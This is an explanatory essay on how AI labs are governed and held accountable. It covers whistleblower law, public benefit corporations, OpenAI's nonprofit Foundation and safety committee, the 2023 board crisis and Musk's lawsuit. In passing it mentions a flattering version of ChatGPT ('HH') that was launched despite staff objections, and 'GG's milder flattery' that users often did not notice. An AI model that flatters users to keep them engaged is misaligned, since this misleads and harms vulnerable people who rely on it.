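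The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to act. By the end of October, twenty House Democrats were asking Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

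Gitau and colleagues support the bill but find several gaps. It covers dangers that a company has failed to "appropriately respond" to, so an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. It doesn't mention visas, leaves the treatment of unvested equity unclear, and omits outside evaluators who test models without a contract with the lab. It also bars employers from enforcing a gag clause after someone has spoken, but not from writing one.

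The European Union's whistleblower directive gives broader protection in some respects. It covers job applicants, suppliers and shareholders as well as employees, and it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*. It can protect someone who goes to the press after official channels fail to act in time, or who reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. But the disclosure generally has to concern a breach of EU law.

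### An employee who objects to a lawful launch

Imagine a product researcher at OpenAI in San Francisco. Her tests suggest that a warmer voice for ChatGPT leads lonely users to talk to it for longer and see their friends less. Her managers hear her objection and decide to launch the voice anyway. She thinks they are harming users but doesn't think they are breaking any law.

She can take her concern to Compliance, anonymously if she likes, because OpenAI's definition of a safety concern includes any risk of harm to customers. But Compliance would mainly check whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. OpenAI's policy says this check is not a formal investigation and that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". The launch of HH, the flattering version of ChatGPT, might have passed the check, since managers knew of the Model Behavior team's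 objections. The policy's only deadlines, two business days to acknowledge a report and 30 days for an update, are in its procedure for misconduct.

She could instead write to California's attorney general. OpenAI says it won't retaliate against staff who report to outside authorities in good faith, but she may not be able to enforce that promise. SB 53 would probably not protect her, because her job doesn't involve critical safety incidents and loneliness isn't a catastrophic risk. The federal bill might protect her if the voice seemed likely to push users into psychosis, but probably not if it made them slightly lonelier.

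She would be better protected if she found a possible breach of the law. OpenAI has said publicly that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. If managers chose the voice because it prolonged chats, she could report a suspected deception of consumers, and California's general whistleblower law protects reports of suspected violations. If OpenAI then dismissed her within 90 days, a court would presume retaliation unless the company showed otherwise. A colleague in Dublin might be able to make a similar report, because the AI Act bans some manipulative systems that cause significant harm. In both places, the employee would have to present a concern about users' welfare as a suspected breach of the law.

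If she gave her test results to a journalist, OpenAI could dismiss her for leaking, and she would probably have no legal protection. She could instead resign, keep her vested shares and criticise the company without using confidential information. That would be the safest way to speak publicly, but she would have to leave out the results that could convince people. This may be why some resignation letters from AI labs are vague.

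## Mission statements and public benefit corporations

A researcher who thinks a warmer ChatGPT would harm lonely users could remind her managers that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Whether that would help depends on the mission's legal force. If the mission is only words on a website, the company can ignore or rewrite it. If it is a purpose in the company's charter, the founding document filed with a state, directors can cite it when they put something ahead of profit. If it is an enforceable duty, someone outside management can go to court to make the company follow it.

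| | Stated mission | In a charter? | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity | Yes | Very large shareholders; two state attorneys general |
| Anthropic | Develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit | Yes | Shareholders with $2 million of shares |
| Google DeepMind | Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity | No | Nobody |
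| Meta | Build the future of human connection | No | Nobody |
| xAI | Understand the universe | Not since 2024 | Nobody |

OpenAI's mission has the most legal force because the company began as a charity, and attorneys general can hold a charity to its purpose. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure to protect their mission, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 listing, but the motto was not legally binding, as Ortutay (2026) points out in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

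### How OpenAI's mission changed

American charities describe their mission every year in a public tax form, and the IRS can use the description to judge whether they should keep their tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | First version: advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity, help the world build safe AI and share plans openly |
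| 2018 | Dropped the promise to share its plans |
| 2020 | Dropped "as a whole" after "humanity" |
| 2021 | Promised to build safe AI itself instead of helping the world build it |
| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Cut everything except one sentence about benefiting all of humanity |

The 2024 form, which OpenAI filed in November 2025, attracted attention because the mission statement no longer included the word "safely". The word had appeared only in the filings for 2022 and 2023, although Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, writes that it was in every earlier filing. The 2024 version is, however, the first that doesn't mention safe AI in any form.

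Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who noticed the change, considers it a sign that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety. In *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, Ebrahim argues that the public will find it hard to hold OpenAI's directors accountable for safety if the mission doesn't mention it.

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks the deletion matters little. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports his argument that the attorneys general still require OpenAI's nonprofit to focus on safety, and that the nonprofit can veto decisions on safety grounds. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general said the company had accepted a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security" (Delaware News, 2025). OpenAI had also used the remaining sentence in public since 2018, so it was replacing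 the wording in its tax filings with its usual slogan.

Fried has the better argument about "safely", because an agreement with an attorney general has more force than a line in a tax form. But OpenAI also deleted a phrase more relevant to its incentives. Every version of its mission statement from 2016 to 2023 described its work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

The 2025 agreement only partly replaces that phrase. As Ebrahim describes it, the directors of OpenAI's business must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security matters, but they can consider money too on other matters. If a chatbot makes people lonelier, directors may consider the revenue they would lose by fixing it only if they treat the problem as a product decision rather than a safety matter.

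### What Delaware law requires

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a type of company that Delaware created in August 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets out the rules.

The board must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. Users are clearly among the people affected. But the law doesn't set how much weight each interest gets, so a board can consider users carefully and still decide that revenue matters more.

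The law also strongly protects directors. They meet their duty if a decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares doesn't by itself make a director conflicted. Dario Amodei, who gains about $200 million when Anthropic's share price rises by 1%, can therefore count as disinterested when he weighs revenue against users. If disinterested directors fail to balance competing interests properly, the law doesn't treat this as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter says otherwise. A company can use that rule to shield its directors from damages.

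Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Together, they must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million in shares if that is less. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, 2% is about $17 billion. At Anthropic's listing price, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, or less than 5% of the average employee's equity, although options and unvested units don't count until they become shares. Anthropic's listing therefore made it much easier to sue over its duty, but the plaintiff would still have to overcome the directors' protection.

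The board must consider users' interests, but users cannot sue under these rules because the law explicitly exempts directors from any duty to the people their decisions affect. Users can still sue for a defective product or deceptive advertising, as they could sue any company. Adam Raine's parents, for example, sued OpenAI for wrongful death.

Every two years, a PBC must also give its shareholders a statement of its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about that progress, and its own assessment of it. Delaware doesn't require this reporting to be annual or public, though Ebrahim describes an annual report to the public. The board chooses the standards, so OpenAI's board could count weekly users as evidence of public benefit, even though Brockman treats the same number as a proxy for revenue.

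*The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that being a public benefit corporation gives Anthropic's directors "legal latitude" to consider harm to outsiders, but that the company wanted more than this for transformative AI. Anthropic therefore created a trust that elects most of its board.

### How a company can stop being a PBC

Delaware's original 2013 rules for public benefit corporations made changing status harder than most charter amendments. A company could drop the status only if shareholders with two-thirds of the votes agreed. Delaware repealed that requirement in 2020, so a company now needs only the approval of its board and a simple majority of the voting shares, unless its charter requires more.

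Elon Musk's xAI has already given up a similar status. It began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment", as quoted in The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. Nevada required a yearly assessment and a public report. By 9 May 2024, xAI had dropped the status, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

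Few people noticed the change. A year later, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the public benefit corporations, and CNBC didn't report the change until that August. If the public had been relying on xAI's yearly reports, someone would probably have noticed sooner that they were missing.

### A feature that raises revenue and harms users

A hypothetical lab has $50 billion a year in revenue. Its product team proposes a feature that makes ChatGPT-style companions send affectionate messages to people who haven't logged in for a day. The feature is legal and would raise revenue by 5%, or $2.5 billion, but it would leave a million users lonelier.

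| The directors' choice | Ordinary corporation | PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Launch the feature | Allowed | Allowed, after weighing the harm |
| Reject it because angry users would eventually cost the company money | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reject it only to protect users, at shareholders' expense | Legally risky | Allowed |
| Are they obliged to reject it? | No | No |

Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013) explains that directors of an ordinary company have traditionally had a duty to maximise value for shareholders. In practice, courts rarely question a board that gives up revenue now to protect the company's reputation. But in 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the directors of Craigslist after they openly defended a policy of not maximising shareholders' wealth. In 2024 the same court dismissed a case in which a Meta shareholder argued that directors should consider the damage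 Meta did to its shareholders' other investments.

The PBC form therefore mainly changes the reasons directors can safely give for rejecting the feature. Directors of an ordinary company who care about users can usually reject it too, by saying that trust is good for business, and PBC directors who don't care can still launch it after a well-documented discussion.

The difference is larger when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Musk's very high offer in 2022, even if they thought he would run the site badly. Directors of a PBC could weigh the effect on users before deciding whether to sell.

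Many decisions that affect users never reach the board, though. For example, managers decided to launch HH, the flattering version of ChatGPT. A PBC's balancing duty falls on its directors, so it affects such a decision only if the directors give managers rules to follow or ask to see the evidence.

### Whether shareholders want only money

Legal scholars and economists disagree about whether companies can be trusted to look after anyone besides their shareholders. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argue that directors have little reason to do so, because shareholders elect them and share prices largely determine executives' pay. In 2019, 181 chief executives of large American companies signed a statement promising to serve customers, workers and communities as well as shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita asked the companies who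 had approved this promise. Of the 48 that replied, only one said its board had. Boards normally approve major changes, so the companies probably didn't expect to change much.

Bebchuk and Tallarita found stronger evidence in a later study with Kobi Kastiel, *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021). Many American states let directors consider employees, customers and communities when they sell a company. The study covered more than 100 sales to private equity firms under such laws. Directors obtained high prices for shareholders and often secured payments for executives, but they rarely negotiated protection for anyone else. A PBC's directors are required, rather than just allowed, to consider other people's interests, but they have almost as much discretion as the directors in the study if nobody can successfully sue over the balance they strike.

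Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales offer a more hopeful argument in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). They argue that preventing harm is often cheaper than repairing it, in response to the economist Milton Friedman, who had argued that companies should make money and let shareholders do good with it if they wish. A shareholder could donate her profit from the companion feature to a charity for lonely people, but she might help them more by stopping the launch.

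They also show that shareholders don't need to be very generous to vote this way. Suppose the feature adds $2 billion to profit after costs and does $3 billion of harm to users, and a shareholder values a stranger's dollar at one cent of her own. If she owns a millionth of the company, rejecting the feature costs her $2,000. It costs the other shareholders almost $2 billion, which matters to her as much as losing $20 million herself. But it saves users $3 billion, which matters to her as much as $30 million, so she votes to reject it.

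With the same values, someone who owns 2% loses $40 million personally and votes for the launch. In general, she votes to reject the feature if

s·P + c·(1 − s)·P < c·H

where s is her share of the company, P the lost profit, H the harm to users, and c the value she puts on a stranger's dollar. With these numbers, she switches sides at a stake of about 0.5%. Dario Amodei owns about 1.3% of Anthropic, so he would reject such a feature only if he valued a stranger's dollar at 2.6 cents or more. He may well do so, given his pledge to donate 80% of his wealth.

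The argument is less reassuring in practice because shareholders rarely vote on product features. Many own shares through funds that vote on their behalf, and they can't vote against harm the company hasn't measured. Hart and Zingales also identify a weakness they call "amoral drift". If a buyer who plans to launch the feature offers a higher price for the company, each small shareholder knows that her few shares won't decide the takeover, so she may as well take the money.

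Both sides therefore doubt that directors will protect users on their own. Hart and Zingales want shareholders to vote on more company policies, while Bebchuk and Tallarita prefer laws that protect the people companies harm. Shareholder votes would do little about GG's milder flattery, which users often failed to notice, but a law could at least require companies to look for it.

### What studies of companies have found

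Research on benefit corporations mostly covers small companies. In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), J. Haskell Murray found that fewer than 10% of the benefit corporations he examined had complied with the public reporting requirement that many states impose. That was soon after most of these laws took effect, and a company worth $1.5 trillion would attract more attention if it missed a report. But the finding suggests that the requirement achieves little when nobody enforces it.

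Public benefit corporation (PBC) status doesn't seem to deter investors much. *The Future or Fancy?* (Michael Dorff and colleagues, 2021) recorded more than $2.5 billion of early investment in PBCs between 2013 and 2019, much of it from ordinary venture capital firms. The investors may have wanted to support the companies' missions, or concluded that the legal duty would cost them little.

A serious commitment may slow a company's growth. *The Impact of B Lab Certification on Firm Growth* (2019), by Simon Parker and colleagues, followed 249 North American companies that earned a private certificate for social and environmental performance. Their growth slowed in the short term, especially if they were small or young. The certificate is separate from PBC status and requires a detailed assessment, so the slowdown may come from the work of qualifying. Neither study measured whether customers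 were better off.

Missions have clearer effects on staff. Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a data-entry company and varied its job advertisements. They report in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019) that mentioning the company's social purpose attracted about 25% more applicants, about the same effect as raising the wage by 36%, and that the people it attracted were more productive. In the earlier bonus model, a mission that attracts people who care about a social purpose could raise the average value of m, how much employees care about users.

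However, a good cause can make people behave worse once they have the job. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021), List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 3,000 online workers and told some that the employer would donate to charity. Those workers were 24% more likely to cheat on their main task. List and Momeni attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done good allow themselves to do something bad. An engineer who believes her work helps humanity might similarly excuse a chatbot that flatters users, though a short online job is weak evidence of how people behave over a career at Anthropic.

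Staff also notice whether managers mean what they say. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015), by Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales, found no link between the values that large American companies advertised on their websites and their performance. Companies did perform better when employees considered their managers honest and ethical. Listed companies scored lower on this measure than private ones, which is a warning for Anthropic, but the two groups may differ in many other ways. *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance* (2019), by Claudine Gartenberg and colleagues, analyzed about 500,000 employee survey responses and found that a sense of purpose predicted better financial results only where staff also thought management had made its direction clear.

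### Nonprofit and collective ownership

Some critics would remove investors' claim on profits altogether. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose turning the main AI labs into nonprofits with a social purpose and collective ownership. They also suggest that governments could nationalise AI development or run it jointly through an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. They argue that companies competing for profit will build AI that serves growth instead of people's wellbeing.

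Evidence from health care supports part of this idea. In a 2009 review in the British Medical Journal, Vikram Comondore and colleagues examined 82 studies of nursing homes. In 40 studies, all statistically significant comparisons favoured nonprofit homes, and in three, all favoured for-profit homes. The other studies had mixed or unclear results. Nursing home residents, like people who confide in a chatbot, often can't judge the quality of what they receive, so they may benefit from an owner with less to gain from lowering it.

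But nonprofits respond to money too. Mark Duggan, in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000), studied a Californian programme that paid hospitals more for treating poor patients. Private nonprofit hospitals pursued the most profitable of these patients as eagerly as for-profit hospitals did. A nonprofit lab that had to cover its costs from subscriptions would still have a reason to make its product addictive.

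The main difficulty is raising capital. A nonprofit can't sell investors a share of its future profits, so it has to rely on donations, loans, government money or its own earnings. OpenAI tried donations first. Its founders announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, but the nonprofit received only about $130 million. It created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024, according to Ebrahim. Investors then provided another $6.6 billion that would become debt unless OpenAI restructured. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI never really chose its present structure, because each change followed from its need for funds.

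Loans would be hard to repay. If OpenAI borrowed at 9%, the rate on Anthropic's chip notes, to cover the $45 billion it expects to burn in 2026, it would owe about $4 billion a year in interest on that year's borrowing alone. Governments could afford the $45 billion, but it is about thirty times CERN's annual budget of about $1.5 billion, and it would cover only OpenAI.

A nonprofit can also own a business that raises money from investors. Ebrahim cites The Philadelphia Inquirer, a PBC newspaper owned by a nonprofit institute. He also cites Health Net, a California health insurer that had to give 80% of its equity to a charitable foundation when it became for-profit in 1992. A Danish foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk through shares with extra votes, although other investors own most of the company. These arrangements make it easier to raise capital, but they also bring back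 investors who want a return.

Collective ownership would be easier to finance if every lab had to adopt it, because the labs would no longer need to outspend profit-seeking rivals. That would require a law, and probably an agreement between countries. If only one lab converted, its researchers would lose their equity and could move to a competitor, and users who preferred a more flattering chatbot could follow them.

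## OpenAI: a company controlled by a nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, the structure some critics now want every lab to adopt. Its founders feared what might happen if one person or one for-profit company controlled advanced AI, so they set up an organisation without shareholders. By 2017 they had concluded that they couldn't compete without a for-profit arm, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). They needed shares to offer researchers and money for compute.

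### The profit cap

In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investment and pay staff in equity. The nonprofit's board kept full control of it, including the power to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI also capped investors' returns at a multiple of their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment.

| Profits due on a $10 million investment | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
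|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

OpenAI designed the cap for a future in which AGI made one company extraordinarily rich. The cap did little to reduce ordinary commercial pressure, because an investor who has made 20 times her money still gains from every extra dollar of profit. The nonprofit board's control was supposed to counter that pressure. OpenAI told investors it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since the directors owed their duty to the mission and might never pay out a profit.

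### November 2023

The board used its main power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, who resigned from the company that day. Investors had no vote. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

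By Monday, Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman a new AI research group and promised jobs to any OpenAI employees who followed them. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened in a letter to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

The staff had money at stake. Before the dismissal, OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, about three times the figure at the start of the year. Shares that an engineer hoped to sell for $1 million would have been worth only about $330,000 at the old valuation, and perhaps nothing if the company collapsed. The engineer may also have admired Altman or been angry at how the board treated him. All of these were reasons to sign the letter, so we can't tell from it which mattered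 most.

Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave believable. It ran the data centres that trained OpenAI's models, had a licence to much of the technology, and could afford to match everyone's pay. Employees who left without Microsoft's backing would have had no computers to work on, and the directors could have looked for another investor if only Microsoft had left. Because both could leave together, the directors risked keeping full legal control of a company with almost no employees. Some of the people who signed might have stayed, but the board could not have found that out without risking the whole company.

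A rival explanation is that the board lost because it explained itself badly. It gave the public one vague sentence and gave the staff no example of dishonesty they could judge for themselves. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that a later independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. The review also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. If the directors had gathered evidence, chosen a successor and spoken to Microsoft beforehand, they might have kept enough staff to survive. Former directors testified in court in 2026 that Altman had misled them, but by then he had been back for more than two years.

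Ilya Sutskever's change of mind counts against this explanation. He had voted for the dismissal and had written other directors a long memo about Altman's conduct, so he already knew the case the staff hadn't heard. On the Monday he signed the employees' letter anyway and wrote that he regretted his part in the board's actions. He said he had never meant to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite it. A better explanation from the board might have won over some of his colleagues, but it could not have reassured him, because he was afraid of losing the company.

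Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission". They had thought Altman couldn't be trusted to run a safe OpenAI. He stayed, the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats, and leading safety researchers later left the company. Some of those researchers might have left anyway, but the board was certainly weaker afterwards, because every later director knew how the staff had responded.

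### The recapitalisation of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The business would become a public benefit corporation run by its own board, and the nonprofit would keep a minority stake and fund charitable work in health care, education and science. Investors wanted ordinary shares, and part of their money would have become debt if OpenAI had not restructured.

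The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the power to resist because they supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and has its assets in California. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. It completed the recapitalisation, an exchange of the old ownership claims for new ones, on 28 October.

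Not For Private Gain, a group of campaigners and lawyers that includes a former OpenAI employee, compared the three arrangements in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The group still considers the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but much better than the first proposal.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Whole business | None | Choice of directors; safety and security decisions |
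| Mission comes before profit | Always | Never | On safety and security |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
| Special authority over AGI | Yes | No | No |

Losing the profit caps may have cost the nonprofit a lot of money. Suppose the caps had limited investors and staff to a combined $1 trillion (an invented figure). Leaving aside its small direct stake, the nonprofit would have received nothing from the first $1 trillion in payouts and everything after that. Under the new terms, it receives 26% from the start. This is better for the nonprofit if total payouts stay below about $1.35 trillion, but far worse if they reach $5 trillion, when it would get $1.3 trillion instead of $4 trillion. Its right to more shares would narrow that gap by an unknown amount. Outsiders can't do the real calculation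 because OpenAI hasn't published the details of the caps.

Altman argued for dropping the caps because they had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with several strong competitors. If he is right, payouts of $5 trillion are unlikely, so the public has lost little.

The change to the AGI terms is harder to value in dollars. Microsoft's licence used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could in theory have kept it off the market. Now the nonprofit can do that only if it finds a safety or security reason to stop a release.

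### What the Foundation controls

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company through a class of stock called Class N. As long as it keeps this stock, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them at any time. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the business or let any other class of shares vote for directors. These terms appear in a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025).

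Other shareholders can't choose directors, but they can dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If the Foundation votes its 26% against a dismissal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. If new share sales cut the Foundation's stake to 20%, 83% would be enough. If enough investors thought some directors cared too much about the mission, they could therefore remove a few of them, though the Foundation would name the replacements.

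Overlap between the two boards is a more immediate weakness. When the new structure began, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. In September 2026, just before the deadline the attorneys general had set, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano became the second Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. Both can observe the company's board meetings but can't vote.

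The other nonprofit directors also sit on the board they have to supervise. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that such directors would find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The attorneys general require them to take yearly training on their separate duties, which may clear up confusion about those duties but won't make the profits less tempting.

The Safety and Security Committee has the Foundation's most specific power, which is to require changes to a model or stop its release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Unless the committee steps in, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal group assesses its risks. Not For Private Gain warns that part-time directors can't supervise thousands of employees without full-time staff and experts of their own.

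Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit tried to do so in November 2023 but failed. OpenAI shelved an Astra model in September 2026, but the committee's part in that decision is unclear, so it isn't clear evidence against him.

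Still, the committee's power may be easier to use than the old board's power to dismiss Altman. Employees who would resign to save a popular chief executive are less likely to resign over a two-month delay to one model, even if the delay costs them money.

It is less clear how much the committee can do for users. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy and Aguilar, 2026) points out that the company's charter doesn't define "safety and security". The committee could probably have stopped the flattering HH version of ChatGPT if it had treated the risk to vulnerable users as a safety matter. The California memorandum offers some support for treating it that way, since it commits OpenAI to reducing risks to "teens and others". A rule about targeted advertising would be much harder to describe as safety, and the Foundation's only strong tool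 there is to replace the company's directors.

### Who can enforce the terms

| Term | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors | The Foundation, through its Class N stock |
| The company's directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Both attorneys general; possibly shareholders, because the rule is in the company's charter |
| The committee can stop a release | The committee and the Foundation, under a contract with the company; both attorneys general if they neglect their duty |
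| Most of the company's directors are independent | Both attorneys general, but the company's board judges who is independent |
| The company reports publicly each year on its mission | Both attorneys general |
| The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | Both attorneys general |
| OpenAI stops competing with, and helps, a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI | Unclear, because the promise is in a statement of principles and not in the company's legal charter |

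The right-hand column does not list users. If they think OpenAI has broken one of these terms, they can only complain to the attorneys general and hope that one of them acts.

California's attorney general can take disputes to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without his consent. He also gets regular meetings with its executives and can hire experts to review major changes at the Foundation's expense. The notice period doesn't give him a veto, though. He would have three weeks to study a deal that might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars and decide whether to sue.

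The attorneys general have incentives too. California's memorandum says that OpenAI provides thousands of jobs and adds more than $1 billion a year to the state's economy, and its first term keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state. A state official who pushes OpenAI too hard risks losing some of those jobs and some of that economic activity. Still, California's attorney general was investigating OpenAI in July 2026, according to Bracy.

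Fried thinks OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement before it goes public if investors won't pay a good price for shares in a company that a charity controls. He also worries for investors because he believes the directors are no more constrained than they were in 2023. His fear that future directors will be too independent is compatible with Weissman's complaint that the present ones aren't independent enough.

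### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's original purpose himself. He had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years, and in 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI for breaching a charitable trust. Donors normally can't sue a charity just because they dislike how it later uses their money. Musk therefore tried to show that OpenAI's leaders had lied to him when he donated, as Fortune (2026) explained before the trial.

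The case made some of the founders' private motives public. In September 2017, while the founders were arguing over who should control a future for-profit company, Brockman wrote in his notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also thought that accepting Musk's terms would take away the other founders' freedom to decide and spoil the deal financially, according to Fortune. In May 2026, he testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money, according to Newsday (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer then asked why he hadn't given most of the stake to the Foundation.

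Brockman's private notes are better evidence of his motives than anything he said publicly, because he wasn't writing them to impress anyone. They show that he was thinking about becoming very rich while he helped restructure a charity, but not that this was his main reason for doing it. He was also worried about Musk taking control, and OpenAI needed far more capital than its donors had provided.

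His stake matters more today than his notes from 2017. He owns about 3.5% of the company, so at the $852 billion valuation, a 1% rise in OpenAI's value makes him roughly $300 million richer. In the earlier example, a feature adds $2 billion to profit and does $3 billion of harm to users. A shareholder with 3.5% would reject it only if he valued a dollar for a stranger more than about 6.6 cents for himself.

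Musk's motives were mixed as well. He had wanted control of the for-profit company and left the board in 2018 after the others refused. He founded xAI a year and a half before suing. OpenAI's lawyers called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor. They also argued that Musk had supported a for-profit subsidiary and that his gifts came without conditions.

The trial lasted three weeks. Musk wanted up to $150 billion paid into OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit company dismantled. On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. Its verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. It also didn't rule on the claim that Microsoft had helped, or on OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved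 improperly by trying to hire away its staff, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury on such questions. Unless he succeeds, the attorneys general remain the only outsiders with a realistic chance of holding OpenAI to its mission in court.

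### Whether the Foundation has its own reason to want revenue

At the end of 2025 the Foundation's shares were worth $140.2 billion, and it had rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. These figures come from a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If OpenAI's value rises by 1%, the Foundation gains about $1.4 billion, or 34 times what it gave away in 2025.

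OpenAI says this money serves the mission. It describes the Foundation as "the single largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success", and has announced that the Foundation will spend $25 billion on curing diseases and on technical work to make society more resilient to AI. If so, more revenue for OpenAI would mean more medical research, and executives would not have to choose between the company's interests and the public's.

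This is a serious argument, but it can also justify harming users. In the example of the harmful feature, the Foundation's 26% of the extra $2 billion is $520 million. The feature does $3 billion of harm, so the Foundation's gifts would outweigh it if each dollar did about $5.80 of good. Directors who fund cheap, effective medicines might sincerely believe that theirs do. They could then approve a chatbot that makes a million people lonelier because they think humanity benefits overall, although the lonely users would get nothing in return.

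It's too early to tell from the Foundation's spending whether the money will do that much good. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, a tiny fraction of its wealth. But it began that year with only $14 million and received its large stake in late October, and it must sell shares before it can use them to fund research. Its grants may also favour the company. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the Foundation will avoid funding safety research that could expose faults in OpenAI's models.

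The Foundation's warrant, a right to receive more shares later, creates a sharper incentive. It pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which requires average growth of about 17% a year. If the price were 9.5 times its starting level a few months before the 2040 deadline, a decision by the Safety and Security Committee to delay a powerful new model could cost the Foundation the entire warrant. Not For Private Gain objects to the warrant for this reason.

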